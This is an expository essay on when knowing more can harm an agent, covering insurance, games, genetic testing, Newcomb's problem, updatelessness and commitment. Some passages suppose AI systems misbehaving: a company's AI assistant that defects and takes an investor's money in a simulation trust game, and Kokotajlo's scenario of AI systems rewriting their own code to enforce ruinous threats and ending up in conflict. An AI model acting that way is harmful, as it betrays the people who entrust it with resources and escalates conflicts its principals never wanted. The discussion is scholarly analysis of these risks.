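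In Hirshleifer's main example, knowledge helps a person only if it is private. Everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have either 200 next year, with probability 0.6, or 80, with probability 0.4. A single person who learns which it will be can sell, at the old prices, claims that are about to become worthless. This raises that person's expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if there is also time to speculate before the news gets out. If everyone finds out at once, prices adjust immediately and expected utility stays at 9.54, because everyone owns the same things and has no risks to trade. Public news does harm when people own different things and could have insured each other.

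If Alice and Bob sign their agreement before the news arrives, the news can't undo it, so committing early is a remedy where it is possible. Hirshleifer thought it more realistic to assume that people have already traded when news arrives, since trading goes on all the time.

Early news may also be useful enough to make up for the lost insurance. Suppose a warning would let either Alice or Bob rescue x of the 100 they were about to lose. Knowing the outcomes would then be worth 5 + 0.5√x to each of them, which is more than the agreement's 6.04 once x is above about 4.3.

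Hirshleifer also described how people can want too much public information, because those who disagree may each expect the news to prove them right. Several owners who are each convinced that their own horse is the fastest might together pay $100 to stage a race, even if knowing the winner is worth only $5 to society. He thought this effect was probably more important than the aversion to news, so his argument doesn't imply that people in real markets will usually prefer to go without the news.

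### When only one side knows

In the version of the example from *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, only Alice can find out early, and only about her own money. If she learns that she has kept her 100, she won't pool, because pooling would lower her expected utility from 10 to about 8.54. If she learns that she has lost it, she will gladly pool. If Bob knows that she has looked, he can infer that she will accept only if she has lost her money. Pooling would then give him an expected utility of only 3.54, compared with 5 on his own, so he refuses. Alice's expected utility falls from 6.04 to 5.

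However, if Bob thinks she hasn't looked, Alice gains from looking. She keeps her 100 when she has it and takes half of whatever Bob has when she doesn't, so her expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3.54, or about 6.77. Bob expects only 4.27, less than he would get on his own. So the harm to Alice comes from Bob's knowing that she knows.

Alice can lose the agreement even if she keeps what she learns secret, because Bob may not be able to tell whether she has looked. By the numbers above, he should agree to share only if he thinks the chance that she has looked is below about 59%. If looking takes no effort and can't be detected, she gains by looking whenever he might agree, so he should assume that she will. She then loses the agreement even if she never looks. She would be better off if she couldn't look, or could prove that she hadn't. Nguyen thinks secret looking may be an especially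 difficult problem for future AI systems that cooperate without any contact.

The economist George Akerlof argued in 1970 that if used-car dealers know which cars are bad and customers don't, customers may refuse to pay more than a bad car is worth, and dealers will then have no reason to sell good ones. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, points out that trade can be restored if dealers either share what they know, for example by certifying cars and offering warranties, or become as ignorant as their customers.

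### A game in which the informed player earns less

Alice was harmed because an option disappeared, but better information can also harm a player when every option remains available. Wheeler discusses an example from a textbook by the economist Martin Osborne. In the version below, someone has tossed a fair coin and hidden it. Carol chooses Top or Bottom, Dan chooses Left, Middle or Right, and neither sees the other's choice. Each cell gives Carol's payoff and then Dan's.

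| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| Heads, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Tails, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| Tails, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If neither player knows how the coin landed, Left is Dan's best choice whatever Carol does. If she chooses Bottom, Left gives him 2, while Middle and Right each give him 1.5 on average. If she chooses Top, Left gives him 0.2, while the other two each average 0.15. Carol expects Left, so she chooses Bottom, and both get 2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

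Now suppose Dan sees the coin and Carol, who can't see it, knows that he has. Whatever she does, his best choice is Right after heads and Middle after tails. She knows he won't choose Left, so Bottom would give her nothing. She chooses Top, which gives her 1 and Dan 0.3. This is again the only equilibrium. The small payoffs can vary, but in Osborne's game the informed player never gets more than 1.5.

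Good's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that looking leaves everything else the same. If Carol's choice were fixed, Dan would gain from seeing the coin. He would get 3 instead of 2 if she had chosen Bottom, and 0.3 instead of 0.2 if she had chosen Top. But her choice depends on whether she thinks he has looked. Dan can still choose Left after looking, but it now gives him 0.2 instead of 2.

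As with Alice, the outcome depends on what the other player believes. If Carol thinks there is less than a 50% chance that Dan has seen the coin, Bottom is still her best choice, and Dan gets 3 if he has secretly looked.

Osborne observes that someone deciding alone can't be worse off with more information, because they can ignore it. In Dan's game with Carol, ignoring the information doesn't help him unless she believes he will ignore it. Wheeler agrees that information can hurt in games but argues that it can also hurt outside them, citing imprecise credences.

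A firm can also be worse off when it learns a rival's move. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) compares a market where two firms choose their output at the same time with one where the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus total output. If the firms choose at the same time, each produces 40 and earns 1,600. If the second firm sees the first firm's output, the first firm can produce 60, knowing that the second firm's best response is to produce 30. The first firm then earns 1,800 and the second earns 900. The second firm would do better if it couldn't see the first firm's output and the first firm knew this.

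### Simulating an opponent

An opponent's move may be easier to see in advance if the opponent is a computer program that other people can run. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

Simulation can build trust. In the main example given by Kovařík and his co-authors, an investor must decide whether to let a company's AI assistant manage $100,000. If the AI cooperates, the investor and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, it takes everything, so without simulation the investor declines. If simulating the AI costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the investor simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company tells the AI to defect only 7% of the time. The investor then gains $16,250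 on average and the company $25,000. They prove that cheap simulation makes it possible for both sides to gain in nearly all games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player.

In other games, the ability to simulate hurts the player who has it. In the following game, the simulator chooses the row and gets the first payoff in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
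| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player chooses Left, which is better for them whatever the simulator does. The simulator responds with Down and gets 2. If simulation is free, the other player can choose Right, expecting the simulator to see this and choose Up. The simulator then gets only 1, and the other player gets 2 instead of 1. Like the second firm, the simulator loses because the other player can count on it to respond sensibly to what it sees.

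The simulator doesn't have to simulate, and the original outcome is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one. Simulating for free is never worse for the simulator than choosing Down, and it is better if the other player might choose Right, so the other player has good reason to expect simulation. If someone paid the simulator to simulate, the original equilibrium would disappear.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose one person proposes a joint business that would earn each partner 100. The second partner will keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. The first partner could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities, and a wrong guess means prison. Without simulation, the business goes ahead and nobody tries to steal. If the first partner can easily simulate the second's choice of password, theft becomes safe and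 profitable. The second partner foresees this and turns down the business. An honest first partner would therefore want simulation to be impractical.

In games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can't help the simulated player or hurt the simulator. Outside such special classes, there is no simple rule for whether simulation helps. Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether it introduces an outcome at least as good for both players is computationally hard in general. They also prove that games are easy to solve if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly and no two outcomes give a player exactly the same payoff.

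These results assume that simulation is perfectly reliable and that only one player can do it. They also assume that the simulated agent can't tell a simulation from reality, which may become less plausible as AI systems grow more capable.

Another assumption is that the simulator can predict even the agent's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so that simulation reveals only how likely each action is. Simulation then no longer helps in the basic trust game. In the paper's version, cooperation earns each side $20,000 and defection costs the investor $100,000. The company can have its AI cooperate just over 83% of the time, which is barely enough to make trust worthwhile for an investor who has already paid for the simulation. The investor can't recover that cost, so the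 investor neither simulates nor trusts the AI. Simulation can help again if the investor can choose to trust the AI with less.

But unpredictable randomness protects secrets. Learning that an agent will pick a password at random doesn't reveal the password, so the joint business could go ahead. The 2024 paper proves that when cooperation depends on privacy, this weaker kind of simulation can be better for the players than perfect prediction. An agent can therefore benefit from knowing less about a partner, but only if the partner can be sure that the agent knows less.

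### Genetic tests and insurance

People may have personal reasons to avoid a genetic test, such as fear of bad news, but a test can also affect their insurance. Suppose someone with savings of 100 has a 10% chance of an illness that would cost all 100, and values wealth at its square root. An insurer that just breaks even charges 10, leaving the person with 90 whether or not they get ill.

Now suppose a test puts half of such people at a 2% risk and half at 18%, and insurers see the result. They will charge 2 or 18. Before taking the test, the person would give up only about 0.18 to avoid it. A perfect test does much more damage. People who are going to fall ill can't buy insurance at any useful price, and everyone else doesn't need it. Facing that test is only as good as having a certain 81, so the person would give up 9 to avoid it. (This leaves out any medical benefit, which could easily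 be larger.)

Many governments have responded by restricting insurers' use of genetic information. Canada and France prohibit it, while Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden generally ban it but make exceptions for large policies or certain disorders. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *From Fraternities to DNA* explains that a 2008 law in the United States covers health insurers and employers but not other insurers.

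Under a ban, customers can know more about their risk than their insurers do. *Adverse selection with endogenous information in insurance markets* (Doherty and Thistle, 1996) shows that whether people lose by learning their own risk depends partly on whether insurers can tell that they have learned it. If insurers can't, someone who takes a test can buy more cover after bad news and less after good news. This person gains, but the insurer's remaining customers are riskier on average, so it has to raise its price. More low-risk people then leave, and the price rises again. Economists call this adverse selection, and in the worst case the market collapses. Each person may gain by taking the test even though everyone would prefer that nobody could.

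Some evidence suggests that people act on what they learn. Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér cite a study in which carriers of the variant that causes Huntington's disease were five times as likely to own long-term care insurance. Other studies found that people with a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease were up to 5.76 times as likely to buy it or plan to.

Single-gene disorders are too rare to affect most insurance markets much, and older actuarial studies often concluded that genetic tests would do little harm. Newer tests add up the small effects of a million or more variants into a "polygenic index", which can partly predict common diseases. In *Genetic prediction and adverse selection*, Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér (2024) estimated what would happen if customers knew their indexes and insurers couldn't use them. They studied critical illness insurance,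 which pays a lump sum when a customer gets a covered disease, using genetic and medical data from nearly 500,000 people in Britain.

The implicit tax measures adverse selection. It is how much a customer would have to pay above the fair price for their own risk if the price had to cover everyone whose risk was at least as high. The table gives the lowest tax among the least risky 80% of customers, all of whom look similar to the insurer. The range for future indexes reflects low and high estimates of how much genes contribute to each disease.

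| Insurance covering | No index | Current index | Future index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 18% | 65–134% |
| Prostate cancer | 6% | 60% | 87–427% |
| Six diseases, men | 9% | 31% | 54–244% |
| Six diseases, women | 9% | 27% | 46–146% |

In *Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (2012), Nathaniel Hendren argues that insurers reject some groups of applicants because people in those groups know too much about their own risks. His research found taxes of 7–35% in insurance markets that worked and 43–83% in markets where insurers refused to sell. By this standard, current indexes would strain policies covering several diseases but probably not destroy them, while future indexes might.

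Azevedo and colleagues also built a model of the market for insurance against heart conditions, in which 30% of customers buy cover when nobody knows their index. This share falls to 21.4% with current indexes and to zero with future ones, even on the low estimate of their accuracy. They caution that other models could give different results.

All these figures assume that everyone knows their index, and most people today don't. The market for critical illness insurance is growing and shows little sign of trouble. If only 10% of customers knew their indexes, there would be little adverse selection even with future technology. If 50% knew them, policies for single diseases would be in serious difficulty with future indexes, and policies covering several diseases would be in or near the range where markets have failed. People who had never taken a test would also be harmed, because they would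 have to pay the higher price or go without cover.

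## Can committing before learning remove the harm?

Alice and Bob keep the benefit of sharing their losses if they sign the agreement before the news arrives. A commitment can also protect an agent from its own later choices. The student who might give up after a disappointing aptitude test could take it safely if she could first commit to working whenever her chance of success was above 0.3. She would then work whether her chance turned out to be 0.5 or 0.9, and her expected gain would be 40, the same as without the test.

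An agent that commits like this decides in advance how the fact will affect its choice. It doesn't have to forget the fact or avoid thinking about it. Committing matters most when someone else can predict the choice.

### A free look into the box

The physicist William Newcomb devised a well-known puzzle about prediction, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or take both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if she predicts that the agent will take both. She is right 99% of the time.

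Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s, rates an act by the results the agent should expect if it learned it had performed that act. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box.

Now suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, at no cost, and the predictor is just as reliable with people who look. An agent that sees the million no longer needs evidence about it, so it takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. An agent that sees an empty box also takes both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the box empty, so an agent that looks can expect only $11,000. The evidential agent should therefore pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. Skyrms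 uses a version of this case to show that Good's theorem fails for evidential decision theory.

The proof gives the wrong weights to the possible answers. An agent that is sure it will decline to look and take one box has a credence of 0.99 that the box is full. Good's formula uses that credence, so it gives looking a value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. But looking is evidence that the box is empty, which violates one of the conditions Schwarz sets out in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*.

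Causal decision theory instead recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already in place and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. A causal agent does this whether or not it looks inside, so looking does it no harm, but it usually leaves with only $1,000. If it could commit to taking only the opaque box before the predictor made her prediction, it would, because the commitment would then help cause her to fill that box.

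In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting a decision, and that evidential decision theory violates this principle while causal decision theory doesn't. An evidential agent that takes one box without seeing inside knows it will wish it had taken both once the box is open.

Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* mentions another case from Arntzenius, in which evidential agents do worse than causal ones. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Without further information, an evidential agent backs the Yankees and expects to make 70 cents a game. Now suppose that before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether its bet will win. If the bet will win, the agent prefers winning $2 to winning $1. If it will lose, the agent prefers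 losing $1 to losing $2. Either way, the agent now backs the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average. It would be much better off not hearing the announcements, even though they are all true.

An evidential agent could also avoid the harm by committing to a choice before it learns the fact. If it commits to backing the Yankees, it can listen to the announcements safely. If it commits to taking only the opaque box, it can look inside and still expect $990,000, provided the predictor takes the commitment into account.

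Some people think a rational agent wouldn't need the commitment. Schwarz notes that in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, causal and evidential agents both take the two boxes and find one empty. In functional decision theory, a newer theory, an agent chooses as though its choice settled what its decision procedure does wherever anyone models it. Agents who follow this theory take only one box, leaving $1,000 they can see in the other, and generally get the million.

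### Making the act depend on the answer

Ahmed and Salow think the sound advice in "look before you leap" is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question whenever this is free. Suppose someone can bet on heads or on tails. If they can also make the bet depend on whether it rains tomorrow, they have four plans: heads either way, tails either way, heads only if it rains, or tails only if it rains. The first two are the original bets, so the best of the four plans can't be worse, by their present preferences, than the better of the original bets.

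This is a theorem, and it assumes much less than Good's. The agent only has to rank its options consistently, not maximise expected utility, so someone with the Allais preferences can accept it. The agent doesn't even have to learn anything. It could program a computer to bet according to the coin's metal and never find out what the metal is.

On this account, an agent should look only when looking will make its act depend on the answer in the way it now wants. A glance at the unmarked clock makes the agent's bet depend on where the hand is, but the agent then makes the losing bet every time. An agent with the Allais preferences learns a complete answer and then departs from the plan it ranked highest. Good's theorem follows from Ahmed and Salow's principle only with the further premises that looking fully answers some question and that the agent will then choose as it would have planned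 to.

Ahmed and Salow don't discuss predictors or opponents. In cases that involve them, their principle requires that the longer list of plans not change how other people behave. In the coin game from the previous section, Dan gets 2 if neither player sees the coin and 0.3 if Carol knows that he has seen it. Suppose he plays through a machine that can sense the coin. If Carol can't inspect the machine's settings, she will expect it to exploit what it senses, and Dan will again get 0.3.

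If Carol can inspect the machine's settings, Dan can do better than before. He sets the machine to choose Left at random 51% of the time, and otherwise to choose Right after heads and Middle after tails. Carol then expects 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 from Bottom and 1 from Top, so she chooses Bottom. Dan gets an average of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49, which is more than the 2 he got when nobody could see the coin. Committing in advance therefore makes the information useful to Dan instead of harmful, but only if Carol can verify the commitment.

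### Updatelessness

Nobody can list every commitment they might need. An updateless agent behaves as though it had made them all, because even after receiving information, it follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $1,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that sees heads and then chooses what is best from that point on will refuse. An updateless agent pays, although it knows it will get nothing in return.

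*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* extends the case by having the predictor return a week later, explain that she has used the same toss, and ask for the money again. The agent has known for a week how the coin landed, but its original credences still give heads a probability of one half. The calculation therefore gives the same result as before, so if paying was right the first time, it seems to be right again.

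Some people see updatelessness as complete protection against harmful information, even though it can seem to throw money away. In *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, Nguyen traces the view that truth can't harm a rational agent to a particular understanding of updatelessness. An updateless agent can look inside Newcomb's opaque box and still take only that box, or hear that its bet will win and still back the Yankees. New facts give it more plans to choose from and never make it abandon the best one, so it has no reason to stay ignorant.

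Committing before learning can remove the harm for an agent with a fixed prior facing a fixed problem, by the same comparison of plans that Ahmed and Salow use. But it doesn't remove every kind of harm, since no policy will spare the dying mother her grief when she reads the letter. When the harm comes from how other people react, committing helps only if they respond to the agent's policy and not just to the fact that it knows something. Bob would share with an Alice who had looked if he could be sure that she would honour the deal she would have made beforehand. If he can't tell her apart from someone who would use the news against him, he will refuse even if she is updateless.

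The case of the Soviet doctors who knew how Stalin's wife had died suggests that a regime can gain by silencing people who know too much. This casts doubt on one reply open to a defender of the view, which is that someone might punish an agent merely for knowing a fact, but that this should be rare because the punisher would have to give something up to do it.

An updateless agent sometimes chooses a payoff that is certain to be lower, but Joe Carlsmith doesn't think this is a decisive objection. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), he suspects that any attractive version of evidential decision theory will need something like updatelessness, in which the agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" some of what it now knows. It is less clear how much the agent should forget. An agent that forgets only the coin toss will pay the $100, but one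 that forgets everything it has learned has almost nothing on which to base a policy.

### Where the prior runs out

An updateless policy is the best one judged by the agent's prior, so it is only as good as that prior. A comment in the discussion *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* argues that the world is so complex that any agent's prior will leave out a great deal, especially about other agents. Building this consideration into the prior helps, but "eventually your prior needs to end". According to the comment, it ends long before the agent has enough information to commit confidently forever.

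This argument concerns what real agents are like and does not dispute the mathematics. A policy can be optimal under a prior and still be disastrous in a situation the prior left out.

If an agent learns everything first and then uses all of it to decide which facts to act on, it has already lost the protection it wanted. If it uses none of it to decide, it is back with its original prior. It could compromise by staying updateless about some subjects and learning freely about others, but it would have to choose which subjects before knowing much about them.

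### Racing to commit

An agent with a poor prior would do well to learn more before committing. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that strategic pressure could push it to commit before it has learned more.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash. The fact that the wheel is gone is harmful information for the second driver. If the first driver had known that the second couldn't see it, the first would have had no reason to throw it out.

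Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose solely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to credible threats, since resisting would have worse consequences, and makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. When two such agents meet, each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. "Before" refers to the order of learning, for which clock time is only a metaphor. An agent moves first if it commits without taking the other's commitments into account, and the other then learns about that choice and adapts to it.

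If both drivers in a game of Chicken throw out their steering wheels at once, they crash. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above what the Nash bargaining solution allows as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a rival formula for dividing gains fairly. When they meet years later, each sees the other's demand as bullying, and they are locked into a war neither wanted.

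Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may make such a stupid commitment. Both would gain from thinking longer, but each gains individually from committing sooner, so they may commit before they are wise enough to see the danger. Even if people rarely carry out ruinous threats, Kokotajlo argues, AI systems may be more likely to, because they could bind themselves by changing their own code, while a person can't become implacable at will. Concern for reputation may also restrain AI systems less than it restrains people.

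It is a standard result that moving first in Chicken is an advantage, but it is a conjecture that capable AI systems would race to commit, and Kokotajlo labels the claims "vaguely stated and weakly held". An agent foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before it's too late" might also fall for many other bad arguments, and so never become powerful enough to matter. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

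If the conjecture is right, updatelessness is part of the problem as well as a possible solution, because becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once. Updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by learning of the other side's threats, but two updateless agents with incompatible policies can both hold firm and end up in conflict.

### Commitments that allow for surprises

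In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin look for a kind of commitment that an agent could revise after discovering it had overlooked something. They use a version of Chicken in which one driver, Alice, faces a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and picks the best response to it. Alice gets −10 in a crash, −1 if she swerves while the predictor drives on, and 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves.

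If Alice's policy is to swerve whenever the predictor drives on, the predictor will drive on, and she gets −1. If her policy is to drive on whatever she sees, the predictor will swerve, and she gets 0. So she should commit to driving on.

But some predictors might be crazy and drive on regardless. If Alice's credence that she is facing one is p, always driving on is worth −10p, so she should make the commitment only if p is below 0.1. Suppose instead that the possibility has never occurred to her when she commits to driving on. She then sees the predictor driving straight at her, which she had thought impossible, and only then thinks of crazy predictors.

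A closed-minded Alice would stick to her original plan and perhaps crash. An open-minded Alice would ask what her credence in crazy predictors should have been at the start, had she thought of them, and then follow the policy that would have been best by that revised prior. If that credence is one half, driving on is worth −5, so she swerves. Conditionalization can't produce this revision, because it only redistributes credence among possibilities the agent has already considered.

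An ordinary predictor can exploit her open-mindedness. He can drive on deliberately, knowing that this will make her consider crazy predictors and swerve. She then gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and his co-authors use the case to show that an agent can't always follow the best policy by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would rather accept the exploitation, which seems right with these numbers, because losing 1 to a bluff is better than facing an even chance of losing 10.

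How an agent should revise its prior is still disputed. One popular rule keeps the ratios between its old credences unchanged, but critics point out that discovering a new possibility may be evidence for one old possibility over another. Macé and colleagues also leave open when an open-minded agent would want to permanently stop revising its prior. It might do so because other agents can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes the policy a more effective commitment. The agent would then have a reason to commit early again.

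### Promising not to exploit a secret

A commitment can also give an agent access to information that others would otherwise withhold. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory.

The territory is worth 1 to each country, and a war would lower each country's payoff by 0.1. The first country doesn't know how strong the second one is. There is a 20% chance that the second is strong and would win a war with probability 0.7, and an 80% chance that it is weak and would win with probability 0.3. Fighting is worth 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. If the first country offers 0.2 of the territory, a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights, so the first country's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Offering 0.6 would guarantee peace but leave it with 0.4. It therefore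 makes the low offer, which leads to war 20% of the time.

A strong country could prevent the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength. But the inspectors would also find the weak point in its defences, and the first country would gain by attacking there. If the strong country would lose 0.3 from such an attack, it does better to refuse the inspection and fight. Both sides end up worse off because the first country can't be trusted not to exploit what it would learn.

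DiGiovanni and Clifton suppose that each side acts through a device, such as a computer program, that can take the other side's device into account. The strong country's device admits the inspectors only if the first country's device will offer it 0.65 and leave the weak point alone. This avoids war, so the strong country gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and the first country gets 0.35 instead of the 0.2 it would have expected from fighting. The first country is allowed to learn the secret because it has already committed not to exploit it.

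The paper proves that such devices can sustain, as an equilibrium, any achievable outcome in which each player expects at least as much as it could secure if all the others worked together to punish it. In the war example, a weaker promise would not be enough, because a country that could only disclose unconditionally would still refuse to disclose.

The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but it doesn't guarantee that agents will find them. Bad equilibria exist too, and the players may disagree about which good one to aim for. The theorem also assumes that disclosures are verifiable and commitments are binding. In the simplest version, a device cooperates only with the exact devices it expects and rejects all others, even those that would have behaved just as well. DiGiovanni and Clifton construct less rigid programs that achieve approximately the same results. They say that systems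 at the time lacked the abilities their framework requires, and they present the framework as an upper limit on how well agents could cooperate.

### Deals between agents that never meet

Both countries could inspect each other's devices. In acausal cooperation, agents cooperate without any contact, each because its own choice is evidence about what the other will choose.

Suppose two copies of the same program are running in sealed rooms. Each can give up 1 to provide the other with 3. A copy that reasons causally gives nothing, because its gift can't affect what it receives. A copy that reasons evidentially gives, because the other copy will almost certainly make the same choice, and each gains 2 if both give but 0 if neither does.

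Now suppose one copy can first find out what the other has done. It then learns nothing new about the other's choice from its own, so it keeps its 1 whatever it sees. The other copy can foresee this and also gives nothing. Looking has lost them a deal worth 2 to each, just as looking into the opaque box lost the agent the million. A commitment to give if the other has given would save the deal, as long as the other copy could predict that commitment.

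Some people apply this idea far beyond sealed rooms. A large enough universe may contain many distant agents that reason much as we do, or as our AI systems will, and each side might do well to benefit the other. Nguyen takes this possibility very seriously but calls it extremely speculative, and notes that nobody has written an in-depth report on the case for making AI systems cooperate this way.

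Nguyen worries that people with access to a superhuman AI could lose such deals by learning too much too quickly. In ordinary life, Alice may get away with secretly checking her own fortunes before agreeing to share with Bob. But a distant partner that cooperates only because it can predict her would probably predict that too. Nguyen doesn't expect people to have the foresight to avoid the information by default, and thinks it would be especially tragic if this led to conflict between such agents.

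The argument has several steps, and they are not equally secure.

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Some deals are good for both sides only while certain facts are unknown | Provable, as in the risk-sharing example |
| Future AI systems could make valuable deals of this kind without contact | Conjecture |
| Their partners could tell what they had learned | Conjecture; Nguyen says there are good reasons for it but doesn't set them out |
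| The AI systems would let what they had learned change their side of the deal | Depends on their decision theory |
| The lost deals would be worth more than the early knowledge | Conjecture; Nguyen gives no estimate |

In a footnote, Nguyen raises a doubt about the fourth step. An AI system that was updateless in the right way could learn anything and still keep to the deals it would have made in ignorance. But those deals would still be possible only if its partners recognised that it was updateless in this way. An AI system that isn't updateless, or isn't sure that it is, has a reason to delay learning some things until it has made its commitments, but the argument gives it much less reason never to learn them.

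### When thinking counts as learning

An agent that thinks before it commits can learn harmful facts even if it makes no new observations. Suppose Alice and Bob will each lose or keep their money depending on digits of pi that neither has calculated. They can insure each other as before. If Alice calculates her digit first, they can no longer make that deal, although she has observed nothing new about the outside world.

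Thinking usually helps an agent, but it can do harm for the same reasons observation can. Working out what another agent will probably do is a rough way of simulating it, and the previous section described games in which the ability to simulate hurts the player who has it. Kokotajlo therefore says that an agent has to decide how long to spend on game theory and on predicting other programs before it makes any commitments. Even an agent with unlimited computing power might not want to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

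One compromise is to stay updateless about observations but learn freely from one's own calculations. Such an agent could think for as long as it liked without fear of what it might work out, which would remove much of the pressure to commit in haste. It would lose some deals that depend on calculations, such as Alice and Bob's insurance against digits of pi. The compromise works best if everyone adopts it, since an agent that keeps thinking can still lose out to one that has stopped thinking and committed.

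Nobody has shown how often real agents would face this choice. Much thinking about other agents is probably harmless, and some of it is needed to learn which commitments are safe. An agent that avoided all such thinking would make its commitments using the worst prior it would ever have.

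## How do people choose not to know, and does it serve them?

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, let researchers publish his genome but asked them to leave out one gene, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and not to tell him which version he had. This is deliberate ignorance, which means declining information available at little or no cost. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero (2017), in *Cassandra's Regret*, add that the question must matter to the person, so ignoring the results of a classic car auction out of boredom doesn't count.

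The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the legal scholar Christoph Engel distinguished six uses of deliberate ignorance in *Homo Ignorans* (2016). People use it to control their emotions and avoid regret, to preserve suspense, to perform better, to gain a strategic advantage, to judge fairly, and to keep information manageable. Blind grading serves fairness, for example, while the student who skips the aptitude test is protecting her performance. People often disapprove of deliberate ignorance because it can be used strategically to escape responsibility.

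### Death, divorce and Christmas presents

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero commissioned face-to-face interviews with representative samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. Among the Germans, 87.7% would not want to know when they will die, and 89.5% would not want to know when their partner will. When asked to imagine being newly married, 86.5% would not want to know whether the marriage will end in divorce.

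Many people also declined pleasant information: 76.9% would not want a friend to tell them the result of a recorded football match they were watching, 59.6% would not want to know their Christmas presents in advance, and 40.3% would not want to know the sex of an unborn child. The Spanish results were similar. Only about 1% of people in either country wanted the answers to all ten questions.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain these answers by anticipated regret. In their theory, people compare the most they could regret about knowing with the most they could regret about not knowing, and avoid the larger regret. Suppose someone would lose 50 units of satisfaction by learning that they will die early and gain 20 by learning that they will live long. They would choose not to know, even if an early death were very unlikely, because the rule ignores probabilities.

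The theory predicts that people who dislike risk will also avoid more information. They did avoid more, but only by three or four percentage points on average, so attitudes to risk explain little about who wants to know.

Most of the questions were also hypothetical, since nobody can offer people the date of their death. Decisions about medical tests are real.

### Testing for Huntington's disease

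Huntington's disease gradually destroys a person's control of movement, thinking and mood. Symptoms usually begin around age 40, and death follows about 20 years later. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene variant that causes it. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to identify carriers, and every carrier will become ill if they live long enough.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it. The laboratory charged only $200–300, but over ten years about 7% took the test, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease.

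Examiners regularly checked the participants for signs of Huntington's but did not tell them what they found. Untested people whom the examiners were at least 99% sure had the disease estimated their own risk at 52% on average, and 11% of them thought there was no chance they carried the variant. They also planned as though they were healthy. People who knew they were carriers were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they were not, but those who were unsure retired at the same rate as known non-carriers.

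To explain this, Oster and colleagues use a model in which untested people can believe what they like about their health but have to act on what they believe. Someone who assumes they are healthy loses nothing by this if they are right. If they are a carrier, a test would let them plan better, which is worth Ω, but would cost them the pleasure of looking forward to a healthy life, which is worth δ. If their chance of being a carrier is p, a free test is therefore worth

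p(Ω − δ).

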